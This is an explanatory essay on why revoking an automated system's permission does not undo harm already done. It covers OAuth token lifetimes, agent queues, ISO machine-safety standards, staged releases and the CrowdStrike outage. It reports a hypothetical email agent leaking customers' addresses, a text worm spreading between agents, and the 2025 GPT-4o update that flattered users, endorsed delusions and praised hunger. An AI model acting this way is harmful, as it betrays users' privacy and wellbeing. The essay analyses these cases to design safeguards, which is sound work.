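# Irreversible Harm and Revocable Permissions in Governing Automated Systems

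## What revoking a permission changes and what it leaves in place

Most automated systems run on permissions that somebody can take back. A driverless-car company tests on public roads under a permit from a state agency. A software update reaches customers after a release manager approves it. A program that sends email on someone's behalf uses an access token, a string of characters that the mail service accepts in place of a password. Regulators, companies and users treat the power to revoke these permissions as a safeguard. Revoking a permission stops the system from using that authority again, but it doesn't undo what the system has already done. Whether anyone can put that right depends on other things, such as backups, waiting periods, the cooperation of strangers and sometimes a court.

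In one hypothetical case, an online retailer uses an AI agent (an AI system that acts through tools, here a mailbox) to answer customers' email. The agent's permission is its authority to take one class of actions, reading and sending mail from that mailbox. One morning the agent starts pasting other customers' names, addresses and orders into some of its replies. A few hours later a manager notices and revokes the permission, which means withdrawing it so that the mail service refuses later uses of it. The agent can no longer send mail, but the customers who opened those replies still know other customers' names, addresses and orders.

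Revocation by itself does not provide restoration, rollback or compensation. Restoration means returning the affected thing to its earlier state with no remaining difference that matters. The retailer cannot do this because people would have to forget what they read, and as Vanlightly points out in *Remediation*, an essay on recovering from agents' mistakes, nobody can unread an email. Rollback is a technical procedure that returns a system to a recorded earlier state or version. The retailer could roll its mailbox back to last night's backup, which would clear the morning's messages from the "sent" folder but would not help the people whose addresses leaked. It would also destroy the best record of who they are. Compensation is a further act that offsets a harm without removing the original event, such as an apology, a correction or a voucher.

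*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses "rollback" more broadly, to mean any voiding or undoing of an agent's actions, including a bank voiding a fraudulent payment or a social media company taking down a post. The narrow sense is useful because it separates restoring a system's records, which is often easy, from putting the affected people back where they were, which often isn't.

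### How harm outlasts revocation

Harm can outlast revocation in four ways, all of which could occur in the retailer's case. The simplest is that the act is already complete. Once the customer has read the agent's message, no later change to the agent's authority can undo that.

An action already under way can also finish after the permission for it is revoked. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, construct a case in which an agent places a message in a durable queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. Its operator then requests cancellation and gets a confirmation, revokes the token, and sees the agent's process exit. All three observations are accurate, but the reservation can still become a completed transaction, because a remote worker picks up the queued message and nothing at that end checks the token again. Zhu and Wang propose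 a fence, which is a check at the point where the effect would occur that blocks anything relying on the withdrawn authority. In their tests, an already scheduled effect went through in two runs that relied on cancellation alone, and in a third that withdrew the authority at its source without a fence. Both runs that added a fence blocked it. The tests involved no real outside provider, so they show that the failure can happen and how a fence stops it, but not how common it is. A fence also does not undo anything the provider accepted before the fence was in place.

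If a mail server checks an agent's permission when it accepts a message but not again when it sends it, replies already in the outbox when the permission is revoked still go out. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) adds the case of a retry, where an agent that never received confirmation of its first attempt repeats an operation that may already have succeeded. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides on agent permissions, teaches a defence that programmers can write themselves. A human approves one exact action, the approval lapses after 15 minutes, and the program rechecks the conditions immediately before it acts. If anything has changed, the program stops and asks again.

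Revoking a permission also leaves in place any copies that the agent or third parties already hold. A customer may have forwarded the agent's message to a friend, or her phone may have stored it. Zhou and Zhang note that a cached result can survive the loss of access to its source, so an agent that can no longer query the customer database may go on working from last week's answer. Chan and colleagues discuss a worse case, in which a text "worm" hijacks one agent and spreads to others through the messages they exchange. Revoking the first agent's permission doesn't stop the other infected agents from sending the worm on. At that stage, the administrators of the messaging channel might be able to unsend it or take it down.

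Finally, the withdrawal may come late. The revocation delay runs from the first harmful action until the permission no longer works. In that time, somebody has to detect the problem, somebody has to decide to act, and the decision has to take effect everywhere that accepts the permission. In software, this last step often takes time, though people tend to think of it as instantaneous.

### How a software permission ends

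Many online services control access through OAuth 2.0, a family of standards that lets a program use an account at another service without holding the account's password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two designs for access tokens that behave very differently when someone wants to revoke a token.

In the first design, the token is only a reference to a record at the authorization server, the machine that issued it. The mail service must look up the token with the issuer each time the agent presents it, so if the issuer cancels the record, the agent's next request fails. In the second design, the token carries its own terms and expiry time, and the mail service can check it without contacting anyone. This saves a network exchange on every request, but a token the agent already holds keeps working until it expires, even if the issuer revokes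 it, unless the issuer and the mail service have some extra channel between them.

The usual compromise is to make self-contained tokens expire quickly. *Access Token Lifetime*, a guide for developers, explains that the program then has to keep requesting new tokens, and the server can refuse any of these requests. The program makes them using a second credential, called a refresh token. Lodderstedt and colleagues require servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommend supporting it for access tokens. They warn that if a server can revoke only refresh tokens, an access token stays valid for a while after its refresh token is revoked.

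After a revocation, a program can keep its access until its token expires. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) recommends a token lifetime of one hour or less, and its sample token lasts 3,600 seconds. Microsoft gives its access tokens a random default lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes, 75 on average, and lets administrators choose anything from ten minutes to just under a day. It describes the choice as a trade-off between performance and how long a program keeps its access after someone disables the account. An hour is thus a fair typical figure for a token's lifetime. If the revocation falls at a random moment in a one-hour token's life, the program keeps its access for half an hour on average and an hour at most.

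Checking a token with its issuer can also leave a delay before revocation takes effect. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a standard way for a service to ask whether a token is still active, and lets the service cache the answer to reduce traffic. A revoked token keeps working until the cached answer expires. Services with highly sensitive data can turn off caching and accept the extra load.

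For email, files and its Teams chat service, Microsoft also has the token issuer notify the service when something important happens to an account. It had tried shortening token lifetimes, but found that this made its products less reliable without removing the risk. It now lets tokens last up to 28 hours because it relies on the notices, rather than expiry, to end them. If an administrator disables an account, the service should refuse its tokens in near real time, though the notice may take up to 15 minutes to arrive. An administrator with the same aim who instead removes the user from a group may wait up to a day, about a hundred times as long, unless he also revokes the user's sessions.

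It can also be hard to know when revocation is complete. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard for ending all of a user's tokens with one request, defines the server's success reply to mean that revocation has begun. A later notice of completion is optional. An incident team that takes the first reply as proof that access has ended could be wrong until every self-contained token expires.

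Delegation makes revocation harder. An agent may give narrower tokens to other agents, which may pass on still narrower ones, and services may check these tokens offline. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes revocation down such a chain as largely unsolved, although standards for passing security notices between services may help. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) includes an option in which every token names its parent, so that a service can check the chain at each use and refuse the token if any token in the chain has been revoked. This allows revocation at any level, but longer chains make each transaction slower.

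### How much harm comes before revocation

When harm arrives as a steady stream of similar actions, a simple sum estimates how much of it comes before the permission ends:

harm before revocation = rate of harmful actions × (time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the retailer's agent sends 40 messages a minute and that 2% of them expose another customer's details. That is 0.8 harmful messages a minute. The staff take 180 minutes to notice and 30 minutes to decide, and the revocation takes another 10 minutes to work everywhere. In those 220 minutes, the agent sends 176 harmful messages.

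| Case | Detect (min) | Decide (min) | Take effect (min) | Harmful messages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 180 | 30 | 10 | 176 | |
| Detection time halved | 90 | 30 | 10 | 104 | 72 fewer |
| Decision in five minutes | 180 | 5 | 10 | 156 | 20 fewer |
| Revocation instantaneous | 180 | 30 | 0 | 168 | 8 fewer |
| Self-contained token with an hour left | 180 | 30 | 60 | 216 | 40 more |

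Each minute the retailer saves, at any stage, prevents 0.8 messages. Detection matters most in this example only because it takes most of the time. Perfecting the revocation mechanism without improving detection would prevent eight of the 176 messages.

The total also depends on the rate, which can be reduced without anyone having to act faster. If the retailer limits the agent to 20 messages a minute, the total halves to 88 with every delay unchanged. A fixed allowance reduces it further. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* suggests granting an agent a strictly limited number of operations, which limits the harm when revocation comes late. With an allowance of 1,000 messages, the retailer's agent would run out after 25 minutes, having sent about 20 harmful ones, even if nobody noticed until the evening. However, the agent would also be interrupted every 25 minutes on days when nothing is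 wrong.

The sum is no use when a single action does all the damage. If the agent deletes the customer database with one command, the harm is complete before detection can begin, and shortening any of the three delays would not have reduced it. The sum also covers only the period before revocation, so it leaves out the replies still in the outbox and the copies that customers forward. And it gives every harmful message equal weight, which is doubtful if one of them has given a woman's new address to the man she moved away from.

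### Reversibility and severity

Quick detection can still help after a single destructive act, because it may determine whether anyone can undo the act. How easily an act can be undone changes over time. While a message sits in the retailer's outbox, the retailer can delete it on its own. Once the message arrives, the retailer needs help from the recipient or her mail provider. After she reads it, all anyone can do is make amends.

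Reversibility also depends on what people did beforehand. Deleting a file is a nuisance if there is a backup and permanent if there isn't. Vanlightly lists the preparations that databases and file systems have long relied on: logging each operation before applying it, keeping old versions instead of overwriting them, and storing backups that the agent cannot alter. Without them, he argues, there may be nothing left to reverse. Judging whether an action can be undone therefore requires knowing who would undo it, how soon, and with what.

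Undoing an action may also shift the loss to someone else. When a bank voids an agent's mistaken purchase, the customer gets her money back, but the merchant loses a sale. Chan and colleagues expect some merchants to resist easy rollback because they cannot plan stock around orders that may be reversed. They also see a moral hazard, in which developers and users watch their agents less carefully because someone else will fix the mistakes. As a possible answer, they suggest insurance terms that limit rollback to users who pay a premium or bear part of the cost. They give physical injury by a robot as an example of harm that rollback cannot undo, which leaves prevention or another remedy, such as compensation.

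The severity of a harm is separate from its reversibility. If an agent moves a pensioner's savings into the wrong account overnight, the harm is grave, but the bank may reverse it in full by morning. Misspelling a colleague's name in a greeting can't be undone, but it is too minor to need undoing. The two interact because a grave harm is often fully reversible only for a short time. If the pensioner's rent was due at midnight, the bank can return the money, but the pensioner will still have missed the payment.

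Rules for agents can easily blur the distinction. UT Austin's slides rank the effects of an agent's actions on a single five-tier scale that combines consequence and reversibility. Email is in the fourth tier and needs one person's exact approval, while deleting data is in the fifth and needs two people or an emergency procedure. That order suits a typical email and a typical deletion, but the retailer's case calls for the reverse, since a company with good backups can restore a deleted table in an afternoon but cannot recall an address that a stranger has read. Courts use a different test, irreparable harm, which depends on whether a later payment or order could adequately put things right.

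## Machine safety standards: stopping a machine before it injures someone

With factory machines, revoking permission too late can mean a physical injury. A power press shapes sheet metal by driving a heavy tool down onto it. If an operator's hand is under the tool, a single stroke crushes the hand, and no repair or payment can restore it. Engineers therefore try to ensure the press has stopped before a hand gets under the tool.

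One common safeguard is a light curtain, a row of infrared beams between the operator and the tool. When a hand breaks a beam, the control system signals the press to stop. In effect, the press has permission to close only while every beam reaches its receiver, and a broken beam revokes that permission. But the tool takes a fraction of a second to stop, and the hand keeps moving in the meantime. If the curtain is too close to the tool, the operator can lose a hand even when the curtain detects it correctly.

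The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the standards for such safeguards. ISO 12100 covers the order in which designers should apply safety measures, ISO 13849-1 covers how reliable a safeguard must be, ISO 13855 covers where to put it, and ISO 13850 covers emergency stops.

### Design, guards and warnings

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of ISO 12100, keeps the three steps of the 2010 edition and requires designers to take them in order. First, they change the machine itself to remove or reduce the hazard. On the press, they could narrow the opening until no finger fits, or have a mechanical feeder place the sheet. Second, where a hazard remains, they add guards and protective devices such as the light curtain. Third, they tell users about any remaining risk through warnings, training requirements and advice on protective equipment.

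The measures come in this order because the later ones fail more easily. A gap too narrow for a finger stays narrow, but even a well-designed guard can fail, workers can bypass it, and people may not follow instructions. A warning can't replace the first two steps. The first step may not be enough on its own, either. When a feeder jams, someone has to reach in to clear it, so the press may need a guard as well.

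Where nobody has to reach in during normal operation, the draft calls for a fixed guard that comes off only with tools. Workers who need frequent access may stop putting the guard back, so the designer should give them an alternative such as an interlocked gate or a light curtain. An interlock prevents the press from running while the gate is open and triggers a stop if someone opens it. A stronger version also keeps the gate locked until the danger has passed. This suits machines that take a long time to stop, because the worker can't reach in too early, however fast she moves.

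The draft of ISO 12100 lists machine characteristics that can make a light curtain insufficient by itself, including an erratic or excessive stopping time and an inability to stop part-way through a cycle. Some older mechanical presses, for example, finish every stroke they start, whatever the curtain detects. A curtain also doesn't protect against fragments that a machine throws out.

### How irreversible injury raises the required reliability

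A light curtain does not protect anyone if a relay or valve behind it has failed. ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of a safety function on five performance levels, from a to e. At level a, the function must average fewer than one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours of operation. At level e, the limit is one in ten million hours.

The designer finds the required level by answering three questions. Pilz's *EN ISO 13849-1*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the first as the severity of the injury: S1 is slight and normally reversible, while S2 is serious, meaning a normally irreversible injury or death. The second is how often or how long people are exposed to the hazard, and the third is whether they could avoid it. The standard arranges the answers as a branching graph, which comes to this:

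| Severity | Exposure | P1: avoidance possible under some conditions | P2: avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: normally reversible | F1: seldom or short | a | b |
| S1: normally reversible | F2: frequent or long | b | c |
| S2: normally irreversible, or death | F1: seldom or short | c | d |
| S2: normally irreversible, or death | F2: frequent or long | d | e |

Moving from S1 to S2 always raises the requirement by two levels, while a worse answer on exposure or avoidance raises it by one. Irreversibility therefore counts for as much as the other two combined.

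A press that could crush a hand is rated S2 for severity. If the operator feeds it by hand on every cycle, exposure is F2. Avoidance depends on factors such as how suddenly the harm arrives and whether a person can react in time, so a fast tool is rated P2. The curtain and everything behind it must then reach level e. If a feeder does the routine work and the operator reaches in only briefly to clear a rare jam, exposure drops to F1 and the required level drops to d. If a small machine could at worst bruise a finger, people seldom touch it, and it moves slowly enough to dodge, the required level is a.

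The graph is crude because it combines severity and reversibility. This mostly works for bodily harm, since grave injuries tend to be permanent, but a badly broken wrist that heals after months fits neither category well. The graph also puts a lost finger and a death in the same category. ISO 13849-1 (ISO, 2023) doesn't prescribe performance levels for particular applications, so two designers could assess similar presses differently unless a standard for that type of machine specifies the level. DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1 (July 2023)*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, does at least require designers to record the triggering event, required reaction and performance level for each safety function. For the press, these would be a broken beam, a tool that stops and stays stopped, and level e.

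### How far away the curtain must stand

Reliability doesn't help if the curtain is in the wrong place. Until 2024, ISO 13855 gave the distance as:

S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance between the curtain and the danger point, in millimetres. K is the speed at which a person or hand approaches. T is the time from detection until the machine is safe. C allows for how far a hand can reach through the curtain before it is detected. A curtain with a detection capability of 30 mm reliably detects objects at least 30 mm thick, so fingertips can pass between the beams undetected. For curtains with a detection capability (d) of up to 40 mm, C is 8 × (d − 14), or 128 mm for this curtain.

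If the press takes 0.30 seconds to stop and K is 1,600 mm/s, the distance is 1,600 × 0.30 + 128 = 608 mm. If it takes 0.50 seconds, the distance is 928 mm. The extra 0.20 seconds adds 320 mm that the operator must reach or step across on every cycle.

The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), keeps this structure but splits the last term. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the new formula as:

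S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

D<sub>DS</sub> is the farthest a person can reach over, through or under the curtain before it reacts. Z is an application-specific supplement for things like measurement error or a weakening brake. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) equates the old C with the new distance for reaching through. For detection capabilities from 40 to 55 mm, its formula for that distance starts at 208 mm, where the old rule ends, so the 128 mm for a 30 mm curtain should still hold. The 608 mm answer is therefore right under the current edition if Z is zero and nobody can reach further over or under the curtain than through it. Otherwise the curtain has to stand further back.

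The choice of K also has conditions. K is 2,000 mm/s for a moving arm and 1,600 mm/s for a walking person. If the calculation at 2,000 gives more than 500 mm, the designer may use 1,600 instead, but the result must then be at least 500 mm. S can never be less than 100 mm. With the 30 mm curtain and Z at zero, the rule gives these distances:

| Stopping time (s) | S at 2,000 mm/s | S at 1,600 mm/s | Required distance |
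|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 428 mm | not allowed | 428 mm |
| 0.20 | 528 mm | 448 mm | 500 mm |
| 0.30 | 728 mm | 608 mm | 608 mm |
| 0.50 | 1,128 mm | 928 mm | 928 mm |

T has to be close to a worst case. Engineers either measure it, taking the highest of ten readings, or calculate it by adding the safety circuit's response time, the machine's stopping time, and a tolerance. The tolerance matters because the result contains no other margin. If the brake wears until the press takes 0.35 seconds to stop, a hand moving at 1,600 mm/s through a curtain 608 mm from the tool reaches the tool 0.05 seconds before the tool stops.

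Better detection can shorten the required safety distance as effectively as better brakes. DGUV gives the example of a robot guarded by a 3D camera or scanner, with an overall stopping time (T) of 0.3 seconds and an approach speed (K) of 1,600 mm/s. If the sensor can detect objects as small as 55 mm across, the boundary must be 973 mm from the robot's reach. If it can only detect objects of 70 mm or more, the boundary must be 1,450 mm away, because the sensor could miss an arm and the designer has to allow for the arm's full length.

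These figures apply only to the approaches that ISO 13855 covers, which exclude running, jumping and falling. The standard also applies only to people aged 14 and over. A child who runs at the press may reach the tool while it is still moving, even if the designer's calculations are correct.

### Why an emergency stop is no substitute

The best-known way to stop a machine is the emergency stop, usually a large red button. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the third edition of ISO 13850, requires it to work at all times and to override the machine's other functions. But the standard classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure and forbids designers from using it in place of safeguards. ISO (1996) had already called it a backup for when, for example, something else fails.

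An emergency stop depends on a person noticing the danger and acting. Suppose a colleague watching the press needs one second to see the operator's hand move in, understand what is happening and hit the button. Adding the 0.30 seconds the press needs makes T 1.30 seconds, in which a hand moving at 1,600 mm/s travels 2,080 mm. Operators work closer to the press than that. One second is also optimistic, because the colleague may be looking elsewhere, in which case T has no upper limit.

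An emergency stop button is still useful because it may prevent a second injury, or limit the first if a machine is dragging someone in slowly. The draft of ISO 12100 also suggests ways to free a trapped person, such as moving parts by hand after the stop or reversing them. This relieves the pressure on a crushed hand but doesn't repair the injury.

ISO 13850 also requires designers to build the stop so that people can decide to use it quickly, without thinking through its effects. In some machines the stop can't simply cut the power, because that could release a heavy workpiece held by a magnet. The stop then lasts until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not start the machine again. With many software permissions, people do have to think through the effects before revoking them. The retailer's manager took half an hour to decide on revocation, and a manager in her position might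 well hesitate because she doesn't know what else will break.

### Machines under AI control

An AI system may decide when a press closes or where a robot arm goes next. The October 2025 draft of ISO 12100 adds "unintended self-evolving behaviour of applied artificial intelligence" to its list of reasons a machine may malfunction, alongside software errors and power disturbances. Under the draft's rules for remote control, an emergency stop at the machine overrides any remote command. If a wireless control signal is lost, the machine must stop automatically.

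These provisions are not final. DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body, lists a newer draft, open for public comment until 14 September 2026. The European Commission had requested standards to support its new Machinery Regulation by 20 January 2026, and IBF Solutions interprets that request as including ISO 12100.

*Artificial intelligence* (2024), a joint technical report by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), distinguishes between using a conventional safety function to guard AI-controlled equipment and putting AI inside the safety function itself. The distance formula is much easier to apply in the first case. If an AI system controls when the press closes but a broken beam still stops it through ordinary circuits, the curtain belongs at 608 mm, as before. If the AI system has to recognise the hand in a camera image,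 the designer needs to know the longest time that could take and have a defensible estimate of how often the system will miss a hand. A planned companion document with worked examples, also titled *Artificial intelligence*, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

A robot that drives itself also shortens the distance by moving towards the person. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 has a formula for this, which applies when the machine's acceleration and deceleration are known and constant. Suppose a robot is travelling at 1,000 mm/s, its controls respond in 0.2 seconds, and it then takes 0.5 seconds to brake to a halt. If it doesn't speed up before braking, it covers 200 mm before the brakes act and 250 mm while braking. A person walking towards it at 1,600 mm/s covers another 1,120 mm in the same 0.7 seconds, so the robot must detect the person at least 1,570 mm away, before any allowance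 for reach or measurement error.

### Applying the methods to software

The distance formula depends on a known stopping time and a limit on how fast people approach. Software sometimes has a known stopping time. If a self-contained token lasts one hour, for instance, a machine designer would use the full hour as the stopping time rather than the half-hour average. But when a queued job can run without another check, there is no stopping time, and the system resembles the press that always finishes its stroke. The same is true when revocation waits for a person to notice something wrong.

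The human body limits how fast a hand can move, whereas a program's speed depends on its hardware and any limits its operators impose. A cap on messages per minute works as an artificial K (approach speed), but it doesn't protect against an agent that can do all the damage with one command.

Where both limits exist, a designer can delay the effect, which serves the same purpose as distance. In the retailer's case, detection, decision and revocation took 220 minutes. If the mail service had held every reply for that long, and revocation had also emptied the queue, no customer would have received a harmful message. But at 40 messages a minute, 8,800 replies would have been waiting at any time, and customers would have waited nearly four hours. If a filter could detect a leaked address within a minute and automatically revoke the permission within another minute, a two-minute hold would be enough.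 As with the light curtain, the hold would protect only against what the filter can detect.

The order of measures in ISO 12100 carries over more easily, because it requires neither number. For the retailer, safer design would mean giving the agent access only to the records of the customer it is answering. The filter and the hold are guards. An instruction telling the agent not to reveal other people's addresses is closer to a warning sign. A designer who followed ISO 12100 would not let it replace safer design or guards.

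## Staged software releases: CrowdStrike in 2024 and GPT-4o in 2025

An engineer can measure a press's stopping time before anyone works at it, but a software company usually can't find every fault in an update before release because its customers' computers and habits differ too much. Many companies therefore release an update to a small group first and widen the release only if the results are acceptable, a practice called staged deployment. The permission here is the approval to release, which the company revokes by withdrawing the update.

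In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to all its customers at once. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but about 8.5 million Windows machines had already received it and crashed. In April 2025, OpenAI tried an update to ChatGPT on a small group of users and released it because those users seemed to like it. OpenAI started to withdraw the update four days after the release began.

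### How the CrowdStrike update caused the crashes

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, checks customers' computers for signs of an attack. A program called the sensor runs on each computer, and CrowdStrike sends it new detection rules 10 to 12 times a day. The rules are configuration data, which the sensor reads but does not run as a program.

In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor that could watch for attacks through named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the feature's definition listed 21 values for rules to check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch because the early rules and the rules in CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard, which accepts any value, in the 21st field.

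On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, one of which looked for a specific value in the 21st field. The company's automatic checker passed that rule because it also expected 21 values. When a sensor tried to apply the rule, it read memory past the end of its list of 20 values, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three reasons why the company trusted the update: a stress test in March, the automatic checker, and successful earlier releases of the same kind. None of those four releases had used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence about the part that failed.

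CrowdStrike already staged its releases of sensor code. It ran each new version on its own computers, then gave it to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules skipped these steps. At a congressional hearing in September 2024, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), CrowdStrike senior vice president Adam Meyers said the company had not treated rules as code because they were only configuration, and had sent them to all customers in one session. Even a hospital that kept its sensors two versions behind could not delay the rules.

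A configuration file that can crash a computer needs as much caution as a program that can, so whether a file counts as code was the wrong test. Speed is a better reason not to stage a release, because attackers change their methods constantly and customers lack a new rule's protection until they receive it. But this fault caused a crash the next time Windows reported the relevant kind of activity, so even a short trial on a few dozen machines would very probably have revealed it.

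### Why withdrawing the update did not repair the machines

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Computers that came online after that were not affected. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That averages about 109,000 machines a minute over the 78 minutes. Withdrawing the update ten minutes sooner would have spared about a million machines if they received it at a steady rate, but far fewer if most received it in the first few minutes.

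The withdrawal came too late for the machines that had already crashed. The sensor saves its rules to the computer's disk, and part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early each time the computer starts. An affected machine would start, read the faulty file and crash again, which TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* calls a reboot loop. CrowdStrike had corrected the update, but a computer that kept crashing during start-up generally couldn't download the correction.

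At first, somebody had to go to each machine and repair it by hand. According to GeekWire, this meant starting the computer in safe mode (a restricted mode for fixing problems) and deleting the file. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers, and Meyers offered to drive ten hours to a CrowdStrike customer. A congressman from Mississippi pointed out that a rural office might have waited days for someone with the right skills. CrowdStrike later provided a USB stick that automated the deletion, and eventually a method that didn't require anyone at the machine. Meyers said most of the recovery came after the company automated the work.

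CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows sensors online was back to more than 97% of its pre-update level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% is close to a full recovery. However, the percentages include sensors on machines that never crashed, so they overstate how quickly the crashed machines recovered.

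In the meantime, airlines had grounded flights, hospitals had cancelled operations, and some emergency call centres had lost service. Representative Eric Swalwell cited an estimate by the insurance company Parametrix of $5.4 billion in losses. Deleting the file restored a computer but couldn't undo other harm, such as a passenger missing a wedding. Another congressman asked Meyers how CrowdStrike would compensate such people. Meyers apologised and said the company was helping its customers get back online, but he offered no compensation.

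### Changes to release and recovery

In the weeks after the outage, CrowdStrike corrected the number of values, made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, and wrote tests with non-wildcard values in every field. It also began to release rules in stages, and by September 2024 each update went first to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to customers who had signed up as early adopters, and then to the rest. Customers could also delay an update further or decline it.

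These measures make another such crash less likely and would limit its spread, but they don't help a machine already stuck in a reboot loop. Swalwell described a mechanism that would help, which Symantec, another security company, built after a 2007 update crashed its customers' computers. When the mechanism detected an error, it automatically rolled the computer back to a working state.

Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) recommends keeping only a minimal sensor in the kernel, because code there can't fail and restart like an ordinary application. An ordinary program would read the updates, and if a faulty update crashed it, Windows would keep running. Meyers defended CrowdStrike's use of the kernel on the grounds that a security product needs it to see what is happening on the computer and to stop attackers from disabling the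 product. He also said that programs outside the kernel can crash, though he agreed that such a crash affects only the program. His defence is a weak objection to Microsoft's design, because that design keeps a sensor in the kernel for those purposes and moves only the riskier work out of it.

### How staged deployment works

Suppose CrowdStrike had tried the July update on 10,000 machines first. A staged deployment would have gone like this:

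1. **First group.** The company chooses the 10,000 machines, and a similar group that doesn't get the update, for comparison.
2. **Waiting period.** It waits long enough for faults to appear, perhaps a day. CrowdStrike calls this "bake-in time".
3. **Measurements.** It counts crashes, false alarms and slowdowns in both groups. It also counts machines that have gone silent, because a machine in a reboot loop may be unable to report that it crashed.
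4. **Stopping rule.** It decides in advance what result will end the release, such as 15 more crashes in the first group than in the comparison group. If that happens, it withdraws the update and repairs the affected machines.
5. **Expansion.** Otherwise it releases the update to a larger group, perhaps 100,000 machines, and repeats the process until everyone has it.

Nearly all of the 10,000 machines would have crashed, and the release would have ended there. Somebody would still have had to repair each of them, but only about one machine would have crashed for every 850 that actually did.

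Regulators apply a similar idea when they require a driverless car to complete a certain number of test miles before it gets a wider permit. AI companies also do this when they release a powerful new model to selected customers first.

### What a clean first stage shows

The July fault hit almost every machine that received the file, so any first group would have revealed it. Most faults are rarer. Let p be the chance that a given machine shows the fault during the waiting period, and n the number of machines in the first group. Each machine escapes the fault with probability 1 − p. If the machines are independent of one another, they all escape with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so:

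chance of seeing the fault at least once = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

For a first group of 10,000 machines, followed by a release to 8.5 million, this gives:

| Machines with the fault | Expected in the first group | Chance of seeing at least one | Expected in the full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 99.3% | 4,250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 850 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 85 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 8 or 9 |

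Staging is likely to miss the faults that affect the fewest machines. A company may reasonably accept eight or nine crashed laptops, but not eight or nine deaths, and no first group of a practical size will rule out a fault that rare. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million fault, the first group would need about three million machines.

The formula also gives only the chance that the fault occurs, and somebody still has to recognise it. If about 20 of the 10,000 machines crash on an ordinary day for unrelated reasons, that number will vary by four or five from day to day, so five extra crashes won't stand out or trigger the stopping rule above. The company would do better to look at the cause of each crash. Microsoft identified the crash reports from the July fault by their distinctive technical details, and with reports like that, even one or two crashes might be enough to stop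 a release.

If the first group shows no failures at all, the formula can be turned around to find how high the failure rate could still be. The usual approach is to find the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the first stage covers 10,000 machines without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a release to 8.5 million machines would cause 2,550 failures.

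The same rule applies to CrowdStrike's record before July 2024. Meyers testified that the checker had been in use for over a decade and that, to his knowledge, nothing like the July outage had happened before. At ten updates a day, ten years comes to 36,500 updates. Ten years without a failure is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to one in about 12,000 updates, or one global outage every three years and four months. Even this upper bound assumes that the next update resembles the earlier ones, but the July update used a field that no earlier update had used.

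### Harm that appears after the waiting period

Suppose an update slowly fills a computer's disk, and the computer crashes after 30 days. No machine will crash during a one-day first stage, so the chance of seeing the fault is zero, whether the group has 10,000 machines or ten million. If the company releases the update to everyone else a day after the first group, the first group will crash on day 30 and everyone else on day 31.

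A day's warning helps only if the company can find the cause and withdraw the update in that time, and if withdrawing it also clears the disks. Waiting 30 days before expanding the release would reveal the fault. That delay may be feasible for a new version of a word processor, but it defeats the purpose of a rule that protects against an attack launched this morning.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its trial

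OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) mentions widespread reports that it supported delusions and destructive ideas. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which the model celebrated hunger after a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations.

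OpenAI had tried the update on a small group first. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, comparing the responses of users given the new version with those of users on the old one, and users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable results over the testers' impressions.

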